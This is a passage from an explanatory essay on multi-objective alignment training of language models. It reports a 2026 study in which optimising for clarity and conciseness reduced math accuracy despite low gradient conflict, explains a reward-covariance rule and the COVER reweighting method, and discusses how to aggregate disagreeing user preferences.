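Keeping every objective can fail even when the gradients conflict little. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained language models to solve math problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They tested nine existing ways of combining the objectives, including fixed weights and multiple-gradient descent, and one of their own.

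Interference meant that one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs with three small models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three objectives. Interference also occurred in larger models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67% to 51% as its responses became clearer and shorter.

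But the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly positive or zero, and moved towards zero during training. If no two gradients conflict, a step along any positively weighted sum of them improves every objective to first order. A filter or gradient surgery method that acts on negative cosines would therefore have had little to correct.

Lu and Jiang therefore analysed rewards instead of gradients. If $s$ is the combined score and $r_k$ is the reward for objective $k$, a small improvement step changes the average of $r_k$ by approximately

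$$\Delta r_k \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_k, s).$$

The covariance is positive when responses with high combined scores also tend to do well on objective $k$. Suppose a model gives a long, correct answer half the time and a short, wrong one otherwise. If conciseness has 60% of the weight and accuracy 40%, the short answer gets the higher combined score. The covariance between the combined score and accuracy is $-0.05$, so training makes the model less accurate.

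This rule did not explain the drop in the mathematics experiments either, because accuracy's covariance was almost never negative. The covariance, like an inner product of gradients, describes a single small step. Lu and Jiang suggest that each model's overall loss landscape explains the rest, because it can make training stall at solutions that favour easy objectives.

The definition of conciseness may have contributed. A response earned the conciseness reward if it was shorter than the average of all responses so far in training, so the requirement became stricter as responses got shorter. With equal weights on all three rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses shrank to 113 tokens and its accuracy ended at 35.9%, compared with 505 tokens and 53.5% when it was trained on accuracy alone.

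In this case, removing objectives worked better for the quality that mattered most. The accuracy-only model was also fairly clear, scoring 89% on clarity compared with 99% for the model trained with equal weights. But a developer who needs short answers can't drop the conciseness objective. Changing its definition or reducing its weight would be a better first step.

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%. That target was so high that COVER increased the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74% of the total. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving accuracy more weight. COVER adds little computation, but it did not prevent a worse failure on news summaries, where equal weights had reduced the average length from 44 tokens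 to about 4.

With multiple-gradient descent, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell 42 points from its peak, the largest drop of any method. These experiments used reinforcement learning with mostly rule-based rewards, so preference pairs may behave differently. They still suggest that low gradient conflict doesn't guarantee a good compromise.

### When one model has to choose

Someone who favours filtering can reply that a deployed model has to give some answer, so keeping people's incompatible preferences in the data only postpones the choice between them.

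This reply is partly right when a model must give a single answer to an unknown user. If 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, a model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. A model that gives each answer in proportion to its support satisfies only 58% on average, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. GDPO's proportional answers suit a model meant to represent a population, but they may serve individual users worse. They are also dangerous for some requests. If a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time because 30% of annotators wanted it to, a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer.

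But choosing A does not require deleting the votes for B. With a low $\beta$, a model trained on all ten votes gives A almost every time. The full data also record how close the vote was, which a cancellation filter removes. A developer who later wants to give the minority more weight needs the original votes.

Many disagreements don't require one choice for everyone. Users can ask for a shorter answer or a different format, and a model can learn to follow such requests if its training data include the context behind each preference. But the developer can't let users decide whether the model helps with a dangerous request. RACO makes the developer's decision explicit through weights, and SafeGrad does so through a fixed priority for safety, but neither method can determine what those weights or priorities should be.
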